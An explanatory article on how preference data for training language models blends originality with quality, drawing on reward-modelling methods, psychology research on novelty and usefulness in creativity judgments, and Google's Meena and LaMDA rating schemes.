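# Rating originality separately from quality in preference data for language models

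## Why a single preference label hides originality

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn by predicting text. Developers then tune them on preference data, a collection of judgments in which a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most preference data consists of overall labels, which are single choices or scores for how good a response is, with no reason attached. In some annotation schemes, raters score originality (how new or unexpected a response is) separately from quality (how well it serves its purpose, including helpfulness, correctness, coherence and usefulness). Psychologists usually define creativity as roughly the combination of originality and quality, so an overall label on a story or a research idea mixes the two.

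### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert's (2025) book of that name describes the usual set-up. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks a point on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Before training, developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Meta used this strength in training Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

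With a rating scale, the rater scores one response at a time, say from 1 to 5, and each score has a written description. On Lambert's example scale, a 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. The score is still an overall label because it combines several properties into one number.

The rater can be a language-model judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses in place of a person. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes a shift toward such judges to save money and reduce variability.

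From the labels, developers fit a reward model, which scores responses. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance that A wins, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. For each pair, training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that grows when the rejected response has the higher score. In Lambert's view, modelling preferences this way at best compresses a reward with many dimensions into one number.

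The language model in training is called the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Song writes the goal as maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability of that response under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. The second term reduces the reward as the policy drifts away from the reference model, and β sets the size of the reduction.

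Several algorithms pursue this goal. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) follows the two steps above but limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and raises the probability of those with above-average reward for the group. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. DPO does not recover information the label left out. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta et al., 2025) points out that such training pushes a model toward preferred responses even when they are not very creative.

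### One label, three raters

Suppose a parent asks a model to explain the phases of the Moon to a child. Response A has the Moon tell the story, complaining that the Sun always lights half of it but nobody on Earth ever walks round to look. It also gives the cycle as 27 days instead of about 29.5. Response B is entirely correct and reads like a typical schoolbook. On scales from 0 to 4, A deserves 3 for correctness and 4 for originality, while B deserves 4 for correctness and 1 for originality, and the rater picks B.

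That choice fits a rater who ignores originality and saw only the wrong number. It fits one who finds talking moons irritating. It also fits one who enjoyed A a good deal but minds an error more. Let each rater's private score be a weighted sum of correctness and originality, and all three can match exactly:

| Rater | Weight on correctness | Weight on originality | r(A) − r(B) | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking A with its error corrected |
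|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores originality | 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% | 50% |
| Dislikes originality | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1 | 27% | 35% |
| Values originality, but correctness more | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 27% | 82% |

Asking the three raters to compare A and B a thousand times would not distinguish them, and neither would asking how strongly they prefer B. Their choices would differ if the error in A were corrected. Overall labels can therefore carry information about originality in principle, provided the dataset has enough pairs that are similar in quality but differ in originality. In practice, developers rarely know which pairs those are, because nobody rated either property. They also pool labels from different raters. If each of these three raters supplies a third of the labels, the corrected A wins about 56% of the time, and the best-fitting reward model scores it 0.23 higher than B. The pooled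 result looks like near-indifference to originality, even though two of the three raters are not at all indifferent.

Real preference labels also reflect other influences, of which length is the best known. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, criticised open preference datasets for not specifying what made a response more helpful, which meant that models could learn to favour long answers whether or not they helped. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that answer style can sway votes and is hard to separate from genuine preference. Originality would be another such influence, and probably a rarer one than length.

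### Typicality bias

Raters who dislike originality may be more common than the example suggests. Typicality bias is a tendency to prefer familiar, expected text when quality is equal. Psychology gives some reason to expect this bias, because people come to like what they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tried to measure the bias. As a stand-in for typicality they used the probability of a text under a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no later tuning. They then split the reward into two parts plus noise:

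r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

If α is above zero, raters reward typical text beyond its real merit. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer dataset in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its predicted chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other datasets, the chosen response was also the more probable one more often than chance, by 4 to 12 percentage points.

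The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The HelpSteer pairs match only on correctness. Raters also scored coherence, but the regression leaves it out, and muddled text is likely to be both less coherent and less probable. Some of α may therefore reflect a preference for clear writing. Zhang and colleagues did not match pairs for correctness in the four other datasets, because most of them lack separate labels for correctness and helpfulness. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments, so it cannot establish what people prefer.

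Even a modest bias could matter where many answers are equally good, as with jokes. Zhang and colleagues put their reward into the training objective and solved for the best possible policy:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers that tie on true reward, the exponential is the same for all, so only the base model's probabilities, raised to a power γ above 1, affect which answers are more likely. If the base model produces one joke twice as often as another that is just as funny, then γ = 3 makes it eight times as often. A smaller β, which lets the tuned model move further from the base model, makes γ larger. The measured α can't be put directly into this formula, because the regression used log-probability per token (the word-pieces in which models handle text), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The effect requires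 only that α be positive. Researchers call the result mode collapse. In one of the paper's examples, a tuned model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same one every time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that estimating the reward better does not solve the problem, since a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' bias.

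Uniformity across many responses differs from a lack of originality in one, but a policy that keeps returning to its most typical answer will show both. It is not settled how much of this comes from preference labels, because a great deal of variety can also disappear in supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model imitates example answers without preference labels. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each stage, on 15 tasks. The version tuned on reasoning traces from two teacher models lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% in DPO. The version with broader training data lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and 23% in DPO.

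Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, saw a similar pattern in short stories by Zephyr, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories about 25% less surprising per token to an unrelated model, and DPO did not reduce this further. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports models that are more varied than the data they should match. Typicality bias is best read as one of several causes, so better labels would leave the others in place. Its share probably depends on the training data.

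### A score for each attribute

The alternative to an overall label is to rate each attribute of a response on a separate scale. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues had about 200 raters score responses individually, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not originality. With an originality scale, response A in the Moon example would score 3 for quality and 4 for originality, and response B would score 4 and 1. A developer could then see how much less original the chosen response, B, was.

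A separate originality scale can improve a model only if raters can tell originality from quality, the combined reward preserves the difference, and the policy responds to it.

A first check on the raters is correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores move together. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. In HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.85. In Open Assistant, a dataset whose volunteers rated other attributes, creativity and quality correlate at 0.34, and humor and quality at −0.10. A high correlation may mean that correct answers are the helpful ones, or that the rater's general impression influenced every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. A low correlation proves little on its own, because raters who filled in the originality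 scale at random would also produce a correlation near zero.

Someone then has to combine the scores, because the usual algorithms need one number per response. If the reward is correctness plus w times originality, B wins in the Moon example when w is below one third, and A wins when it is above. Choosing w means deciding how much error an original answer may contain, and a fixed w applies that decision to bedtime stories and medical questions alike. More generally, Song notes that a single number fixes one trade-off and that training can favour whichever part is easiest to improve. A developer who collects careful separate scores but gives originality a tiny weight may end up with much the same model as before.

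Training can reinforce only what the policy already produces at least sometimes. Under GRPO, if every story sampled for a prompt earns the same originality score, that score cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and the policy learns nothing from it. Similarly, Song points out that even an expert cannot give a meaningful preference between nearly identical candidates. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can also limit originality, because the most original responses are often ones that model makes improbable. A policy can also raise its originality score without becoming usefully more original. Ismayilzada and colleagues, who build separate scores for novelty, surprise, diversity and quality into DPO, measure surprise by how improbable a text is under a reference model, and gibberish would score very well on that measure alone.

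## Novelty and usefulness as the two criteria of creativity

The distinction between originality and quality comes from the psychology of creativity, where researchers usually call the two novelty and usefulness. Psychologists have used these criteria since the 1950s and have measured how much each contributes to people's judgments of creativity. Those contributions depend on the kind of idea and on who is judging, so a rating of "creativity" can mean different things in different datasets.

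### The standard definition

Creativity research grew quickly after J. P. Guilford urged American psychologists to take up the subject in 1950. Guilford defined creativity, in the narrow sense, as the abilities most characteristic of creative people. Three years later Morris Stein offered a less circular definition: a novel work that a group accepts as "tenable or useful or satisfying" at some point in time. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* quotes both definitions and notes that Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger later credited Stein with the first clear scholarly one.

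Stein's "or" allows a bridge to qualify by being useful and a poem by satisfying its readers. Frank Barron's 1955 version sounds stricter, since it requires an idea to be adaptive to reality. Kittel (2022), in the master's thesis *Alternative Methods to Evaluate Divergent Thinking Tasks*, illustrates the requirement with a lecturer who hangs tinsel all over the hall to make the lectures more original. Nobody has seen this done before, but it adds nothing to the lecture.

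In 2012 Runco and Jaeger stated the two criteria in what researchers now call the standard definition, quoted in *Intelligence and Creativity*: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness". Other authors use related terms, which Colin (2017) lists in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*: uncommon, unique and non-obvious for originality, and appropriate, correct, relevant and valuable for effectiveness. *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* reports that Sarkar and Chakrabarti reviewed more than 200 definitions and could sort the factors in them into novelty and value.

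The synonyms for effectiveness have a wider range of meanings than those for originality. Correctness, value and feasibility are different properties, for example, and an idea can have one without another. Kittel cites work that splits usefulness into value and feasibility for this reason, so that a radical idea can be high in value but low in feasibility. The term "quality" in preference data is equally broad.

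The usual argument for a second criterion is that novelty alone is too easy to achieve. According to *Creativity in AI* (2024), many theorists want a value criterion to filter out original nonsense, such as the output of a random process. Some researchers would drop this criterion. In the visual arts, being the first to do something can itself be the value, and Robert Weisberg has proposed defining creativity as intentional novelty, which excludes random processes without requiring the result to be good. Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, objects that studies using the standard definition tend to rely on outsiders' judgments rather than on what the creator considers new and useful. This objection is serious for a theory of creative thinking but minor for annotation, which is meant to collect outsiders' judgments.

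Colin's own objection, which matters more here, is that originality is always relative to a group or a history, and effectiveness to some set of goals or values, yet the definition doesn't specify which ones. Colin compares Betty, a New Caledonian crow who made a tool to reach food, with Vincent van Gogh. Betty had never made such a tool or seen another crow make one, so the tool was original for her. Van Gogh's originality is judged against the history of painting. A rater scoring a story for novelty must also choose what to compare it with. If the instructions don't specify a comparison, the rater will choose one without reporting it.

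### Surprise, and why Simonton multiplies

Some definitions add a third criterion. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) starts from the American rule that an invention must be new, useful and nonobvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. Simonton renames nonobviousness "surprise" and notes that Jerome Bruner had already written of "effective surprise" in 1962 and that Margaret Boden had required creative ideas to be novel, valuable and surprising.

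Surprise separates new but routine ideas from those an expert would not have reached by applying existing knowledge. In Simonton's example, Michelson and Morley failed in the 1880s to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz and FitzGerald explained the result within classical physics by supposing that moving objects contract. Einstein's special relativity yields the same equations, so Simonton treats the two explanations as equally novel and useful. But relativity gave up premises that classical physicists took for granted, which makes it more surprising and therefore more creative under the three-criterion definition.

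Simonton then writes creativity as a product,

C = N × U × S

where N, U and S are novelty, utility (Simonton's word for usefulness) and surprise, each running from 0 to 1. The reason for multiplying is easiest to see with the first two alone. A person who invents the wheel today has produced something very useful with no novelty. A person who designs an aeroplane made entirely of cinder blocks has produced something novel that will never leave the runway.

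| Idea | Novelty | Usefulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvented wheel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cinder-block aeroplane | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Idea that is middling on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Simonton says that a sum would make the wheel and the aeroplane "extremely creative". That is a slight overstatement, because each gets only half the maximum, but the objection is sound because a sum, unlike a product, lets one criterion make up for a complete lack of the other. Under a product, different combinations of values can still give the same score. For example, an idea with N = 0.5, U = 1 and S = 0.5 is as creative as one with N = 1, U = 0.5 and S = 0.5.

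Multiplying novelty by usefulness requires scales with a true zero, as Simonton points out, and ordinary rating scales do not have one. In *The power of emojis*, an experiment on leaders' messages to their teams, two coders rated advertising slogans for a veggie burger from 1 to 7 on novelty and on usefulness, and the researchers multiplied the ratings. On that scale, a slogan rated 7 for novelty and 1 for usefulness scores 7, while a slogan rated 3 and 2 scores 6. If the same seven steps are numbered 0 to 6, the scores become 0 and 2, so the order reverses even though the coders' judgments are the same. Developers who multiply the two scores into a reward face the same problem.

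If raters judge creativity as Simonton's formula defines it, making an idea more useful should raise its creativity rating in proportion to its novelty, so an idea with no novelty should gain nothing from being practical. Likewise, novelty should not raise the rating of a useless idea.

### How much each criterion counts

In *Are Creative Ideas Novel and Useful?*, Diedrich, Benedek and colleagues (2015) collected ideas from 1,500 people using two tasks. One was the verbal alternative uses task, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a brick. In the other, people completed drawings. Eighteen judges rated the ideas for novelty, usefulness and creativity.

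Novelty predicted creativity far better than usefulness did. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) report standardised coefficients of 0.75 to 0.81 for novelty and 0.26 to 0.32 for usefulness in *Evaluating Creativity*. Among equally useful ideas, one that was a standard deviation more novel scored roughly 0.78 standard deviations higher on creativity. If we take the midpoint of each range and ignore any interaction, an idea one standard deviation above average on novelty and one below on usefulness would score about half a standard deviation above average on creativity.

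Usefulness predicted creativity only among highly novel ideas, so Diedrich and colleagues call novelty a first-order criterion and usefulness a second-order one. This partly agrees with Simonton's product, under which a useful idea gets no credit if it isn't novel. But the product treats the two criteria symmetrically, whereas they put novelty first.

The meaning of the high coefficient for novelty depends on whether each judge rated one criterion or all three. According to the study's abstract, the judges evaluated ideas for "novelty, usefulness, or creativity", which suggests one criterion per judge. But Lloyd-Cox and colleagues describe 18 participants who rated all three, so it is unclear which design was used. If different people supplied the novelty and creativity scores, the coefficient shows that they agreed about which ideas stand out. If the same people supplied both, it may be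 partly due to judges calling an idea creative to be consistent with having just called it novel.

The experiment by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues reduces this problem. They asked 121 people to rate two kinds of ideas from 1 to 7: 48 uses for a table or a shoe, and 10 real proposals for reviving cities and regions in economic decline. Participants rated every idea of one kind on a single criterion before moving to another block, which is also a remedy for the halo effect. Half began with novelty and half with usefulness. All of them rated creativity last, and they didn't know beforehand that they would be asked to. The instructions described novelty as how "novel, unusual, or unexpected" an idea was and usefulness as how "useful, effective, or practical" it was. The researchers deliberately left "creative" undefined.

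Lloyd-Cox and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or answered at random, then fitted a separate regression for each remaining participant and averaged the coefficients. They also fitted mixed-effects models, which jointly estimate the group's weights and each person's deviation from them.

| Ideas | Novelty, average of individual regressions | Usefulness, average of individual regressions | Novelty, mixed model | Usefulness, mixed model |
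|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a table or shoe | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Urban projects | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Three of the four pairs agree closely. The fourth, usefulness for tables and shoes, changes sign, most likely because the printed 0.08 is missing a minus sign. With +0.08, the reported t-test between the two kinds of ideas (t = 7.43) is possible only if participants' usefulness coefficients for household objects and urban projects correlated at about 0.8, which is hard to believe for such noisy estimates. With −0.08, the correlation would be a more ordinary 0.2. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues also discuss the relation as negative. With either figure, practicality added little or nothing to the creativity of a new use for a shoe, and may have slightly reduced it.

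For the urban projects, more useful ideas were clearly rated as more creative, which makes it hard to find one correct set of fixed weights for novelty and usefulness. With the mixed-model weights, an idea one standard deviation above average on novelty and one below on usefulness would be about 0.6 standard deviations above average on creativity if it is a use for a shoe, but less than 0.2 above if it is a plan for a city. Weights fitted to one kind of idea would give inaccurate predictions for the other, and weights fitted to a mixture would depend on its proportions. The same problem would arise, with a wider range of tasks, for a model trained to predict creativity ratings across a general-purpose preference dataset.

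The experiment does not show that real-world relevance caused the shift, although Lloyd-Cox and colleagues interpret it that way. The projects were described in two paragraphs each and the household uses in a few words. There were also far fewer projects, and the researchers had removed the five with the most variable ratings. Any of these differences could have changed the weights. Their interpretation gets some support from a qualitative study they cite, in which raters of scientific ideas treated novelty and usefulness as equally important. But in *Creativity of products as meant by ordinary people*, more than 70 people judged eight products, and novelty was still the main predictor and usefulness a minor one, so a concrete, usable object is evidently not enough to make people weigh the two criteria equally.

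Raters also weighed the two criteria differently from one another, and letting each participant have personal weights improved the fit for both kinds of ideas. These weights varied partly with personality. People who scored higher on openness, a trait that covers imagination and artistic curiosity, gave more weight to novelty when judging uses for objects and more to usefulness when judging projects, though the correlations were small (0.23 and 0.20). Lloyd-Cox and colleagues had expected both open people and risk-takers to favour novelty for both kinds of ideas, but risk-takers weighed the criteria much like anyone else. Even the best models explained only about half of the variation in creativity ratings for household objects and about a third for projects, so people were also responding to other things or rating inconsistently.

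The interaction that Diedrich and colleagues found only partly reappeared. For household objects, usefulness lowered the creativity ratings of ordinary ideas and made no difference to those of novel ones. For the urban projects, there was no significant interaction. Under Simonton's multiplicative formula, usefulness should raise the creativity of novel ideas in both cases. The formula is better read as a proposal about what "creative" ought to mean than as a description of how people rate creativity.

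### Why novel ideas often look less useful

Several studies have found that ideas rated as more novel tend to be rated as less useful. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues cite three, including the one by Diedrich and colleagues. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* describes the relationship as modest but consistent, without implying that more novel ideas are always less useful.

*Moderating Effect of Novelty Seeking Trait on the Usefulness Undervaluation Bias* (Hattori, Yamakawa and Miwa, 2024) reports a much larger correlation of −0.69 between average novelty and average usefulness, based on 211 people in Japan rating 18 stationery products. Much of that correlation follows from the choice of products. Six were winners of an idea contest, picked to be both novel and useful. Six were inventions of the first author, meant to be novel and useless, and six were ordinary goods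 already on sale. The set had no products that lacked both novelty and usefulness. If "high" counts as 1 and "low" as 0, equal numbers of these three types correlate at −0.5 before anyone rates them. Adding six products that lacked both qualities would bring that correlation to zero.

A milder version of the same effect could occur in any collection of ideas. People rarely write down ideas that are neither novel nor useful, and researchers rarely keep the few that are written down. Without those ideas, the rest will tend to show a trade-off between novelty and usefulness, even if the two are unrelated among all the ideas people might have had.

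Hattori and colleagues favour the explanation that people rate novel products as less useful because it is hard to tell whether an unfamiliar thing will work, and they dislike the risk. As evidence, they report that the link between higher novelty and lower usefulness was weaker among people who enjoy new experiences. Everyone saw the same 18 products, so this difference between people can't come from the products alone. The difference was small, with a coefficient of about −0.22 for someone one standard deviation above average in novelty seeking and −0.32 for someone one below. The study also measured usefulness only through people's opinions, so it can't show that they undervalued the novel products.

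The correlation between novelty and usefulness can also be positive. *Stage 2 Registered Report Personal factors and group creative outcomes*, a meta-analysis of creativity in groups, reports a correlation of +0.47, though from only two studies and with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.85. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues report −0.09 for household objects and +0.49 for urban projects, but they correlated each participant's average ratings. The +0.49 therefore means that participants who gave the projects higher novelty ratings on average also gave them higher usefulness ratings, not that the more novel projects were more useful.

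One possible reading of the negative correlation between novelty and usefulness is that creativity is a single property, in which ideas gain novelty by giving up usefulness and the best ideas balance the two. Scoring them separately would then miss how they fit together, which is what matters. Kittel tested a similar idea with 198 students, some of whom rated ideas on novelty and usefulness separately while others used one scale for "original usefulness". The combined scale's results had more face validity, meaning that they looked more like a sensible measure of creativity to the people who had used it. As an example of what separate scores can get wrong, Kittel describes making students stand up every fifteen minutes to keep them awake. This might be quite new and is perfectly feasible, but few people would call it especially creative. However, Kittel concludes that agreement between raters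 using the combined scale needs to improve.

The alternative is that novelty and usefulness are separate properties, and that people call an idea creative when it has both. This fits the evidence better. If the two were a single property with a built-in trade-off, their correlation should not be negative in one collection of ideas and positive in another. Even Hattori and colleagues' correlation of −0.69 leaves about half of the variation in either rating unexplained by the other. In *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas*, Dean, Hender and colleagues (2006) built scales with a written description for each level, and found that the scales clearly distinguished between dimensions of idea quality, with high agreement between raters. In an experiment reported in *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations*, people who judged unusual uses for objects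 while distracted gave higher novelty ratings than people who could concentrate, but not higher usefulness ratings. Distraction should have affected both ratings if they measured the same property.

Novelty and usefulness could still trade off in practice, since unusual ideas may well be harder to make work, for people and for language models. Whether they do depends on which ideas are available, and finding out requires separate scores for originality and quality.

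### What a "creativity" question collects

A rater who answers "How creative is this response?" combines novelty and usefulness using weights that nobody records. Going by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, raters will weight novelty heavily for a playful prompt and less heavily for a practical one, and the weights will vary from rater to rater. Some of the modest correlation between creativity and quality in the Open Assistant data may exist because raters count quality as part of creativity. Adding a creativity score to a helpfulness score would then count some of the quality twice.

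People also judge creativity by standards other than novelty and usefulness. Earlier research identified 26 standards that people apply, including brand name, mass-market appeal and fashionability. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six language models, mostly small or older ones, to rate how important each standard was. On average the models treated 17 of the 26 as important, rating novelty highest and most of the social and commercial standards near the bottom. The number ranged from 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 20 for GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast. In a further experiment with 15 Kickstarter products, information about a product's social and market context significantly changed people's creativity ratings but hardly changed the models' ratings. Replacing human raters with a language-model judge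 can therefore change what a creativity score measures, even if the wording of the question stays the same.

Asking raters about novelty avoids most of this, provided the instructions are actually about novelty. In *A New Perspective on the Multidimensionality of Divergent Thinking Tasks* (Forthmann, Bürkner and colleagues, 2019), raters scored sets of ideas on three classic signs of originality: uncommonness, remoteness from everyday uses, and cleverness. The rating guide describes clever ideas as ones that strike people as "insightful, ironic, humorous, fitting, or smart", and adds that a random or inappropriate response is uncommon but not creative. These rules are reasonable for finding creative people, but they bring quality back into a score that a developer might label originality. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues' wording, "novel, unusual, or unexpected", leaves quality out.

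If the novelty score ignores quality, gibberish can get the top score, as it can on Ismayilzada and colleagues' measure of surprise. A novelty score is therefore of little use for training without a quality score for the same response. To settle Colin's question, the instructions also need to specify what the response should be compared with. A children's rhyme about the Moon may be new to the rater, familiar to anyone who reads to children, and nearly identical to the last fifty rhymes the same model wrote.

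## Sensibleness, specificity and interestingness in dialogue training

Google's chatbot researchers developed an early way to link a novelty score to a quality score. Raters answered a short series of yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation and, later, whether it was interesting. In 2020 the researchers used the first two questions to evaluate a chatbot called Meena. In 2022 they added interestingness and trained a larger model, LaMDA, on the answers. LaMDA powered the first version of Bard, later renamed Gemini. Both models are now obsolete, but Google described LaMDA in enough detail to trace a rating for something close to originality from the raters' instructions to the finished chatbot.

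### Meena and the dull reply

Chatbots of the late 2010s often answered vaguely, because a vague reply is hard to fault. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) built GenericBot to show how much vague replies could distort an evaluation. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Paid online crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot.

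Sensibleness alone therefore rewards a chatbot for taking no risks, so Adiwardana and colleagues also asked whether each reply was specific to its context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific, but "That's nice" is not, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. Raters answered this question only if they had called the reply sensible; otherwise, the answer counted as no. None of GenericBot's replies were rated specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. The final score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the mean of the two percentages. GenericBot scores 35% and DialoGPT 51%, which is the right order.

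A reply can be specific without being original. Many tennis fans say they like Roger Federer, for example. But a reply that fits any conversation is usually predictable, and the most predictable replies were dull. When the researchers had a version of Meena search for its most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", seven of the top ten were variations on saying it didn't like the ocean but loved it, and the other three asked why the user didn't like the ocean. Drawing 20 replies at random and keeping the most probable one gave much more varied and informative answers.

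Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of social media conversation, without using the ratings. The versions that predicted better also scored higher on SSA. In open-ended chats, the full system scored 79% on SSA, compared with 86% for people. People's replies made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, so even good conversations contain many generic replies.

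In pilot studies, Adiwardana and colleagues found that further questions added no information and that more subjective ones lowered agreement between raters. Raters already agreed less on specificity than on sensibleness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 compared with 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The team suggested humor as a possible later addition, but raters would probably agree even less on a question like that.

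### What counted as interesting

Two years later, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) argued in *LaMDA* that chatbots had improved so much that the two questions were no longer enough to judge their answers. Asked how to throw a ball, a model could answer that you first pick it up and then throw it. This makes sense and is specific to the question, but a better answer would explain how to hold the ball, swing the arm and let go.

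To capture the difference, the researchers added a label for interestingness. Crowdworkers were to choose "Interesting" if the reply would "likely catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity", or if it was "insightful, unexpected, or witty". They were to choose "Not interesting" if the reply was monotonous and predictable, or if they were unsure.

Of these words, only "unexpected" refers directly to originality. Insight is partly a matter of quality, and the better answer about the ball is more informative rather than more original. A LaMDA rater could label both a familiar but absorbing anecdote and a strange new idea as interesting. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues describe novelty much more narrowly, as "novel, unusual, or unexpected".

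Thoppilan and colleagues also counted interestingness as part of quality, which they defined as the average of the three percentages. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in Google's announcement, also titled *LaMDA*, justified this by saying that insightful, unexpected or witty replies are more likely to improve dialogue. By contrast, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, classed specificity as quality but interestingness as preference, a more subjective category that also includes enjoyment. They noted that a reader can think a story is good without liking it. Their classification is more useful for studying originality, because averaging all three labels hides a trade-off between being sensible and being interesting.

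*Appropriateness is all you need!* (2023), an outside overview of Google's metrics, calls the three-part score an upgrade of Meena's. The newer score covers more, but it may not be more reliable. Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine patterns of disagreement between their crowdworkers, although Meena's developers had avoided more subjective questions because raters disagreed about them.

### How the gates shaped the labels

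To collect the ratings, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, on any topic they liked. The paper gives the total as 121,000 turns in its text and 61,000 in a table. The smaller number is about half the larger, so it probably includes only LaMDA's turns, which were the ones that needed ratings.

Five other crowdworkers then judged each response, answering yes, no or maybe to each question. A response was labeled sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them answered yes to that question. Anyone who did not answer yes on sensibleness skipped the other two questions, and anyone who did not answer yes on specificity skipped interestingness. Skipped questions counted as no.

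A striking but nonsensical reply could therefore never count as interesting. This solves the problem of gibberish scoring well on novelty and saves raters some work, but it discards information about original replies with flaws. Under LaMDA's instructions, raters had to mark a reply as not making sense if anything in it was "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". In the earlier example about the phases of the Moon, response A was a lively story with one wrong number. A rater who noticed the number would have had to reject the story, which would label it uninteresting, like a string of random words, so a developer could not tell from the labels that the story was worth correcting.

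The gates also made it harder for a reply to earn the interestingness label if raters disagreed about whether it made sense. Suppose each rater who reaches the interestingness question has a 70% chance of saying yes. If all five reach it, the reply has an 84% chance of getting at least three votes. If two reject the reply as nonsense, the other three must all say yes, and the chance drops to 34%. Unusual replies are probably more likely than ordinary ones to divide raters over whether they make sense.

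Gating also creates correlations between the labels. Suppose that half of a model's replies are specific, and that raters would find 32% of replies interesting, regardless of specificity. Gating labels every generic reply uninteresting, so only 16% of all replies are labeled interesting, and the correlation between the two labels rises from zero to more than 0.4. Before fine-tuning, the largest LaMDA model had labeled rates of specificity and interestingness close to these. A correlation between gated labels is therefore poor evidence of a halo effect, since much of it would appear even if every rater judged the attributes separately.

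The requirement that a reply be specific before it can count as interesting is harder to justify than the requirement that it be sensible. When Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated XiaoIce, a Mandarin-speaking chatbot, volunteers found that its generic replies had a fun personality, even when they had little to do with the conversation. Under LaMDA's rules, none of those replies could have counted as interesting, however funny. Without the specificity requirement, raters could still have used the interestingness question to mark down a joke that fits any conversation, which may well be less original than one made for the occasion.

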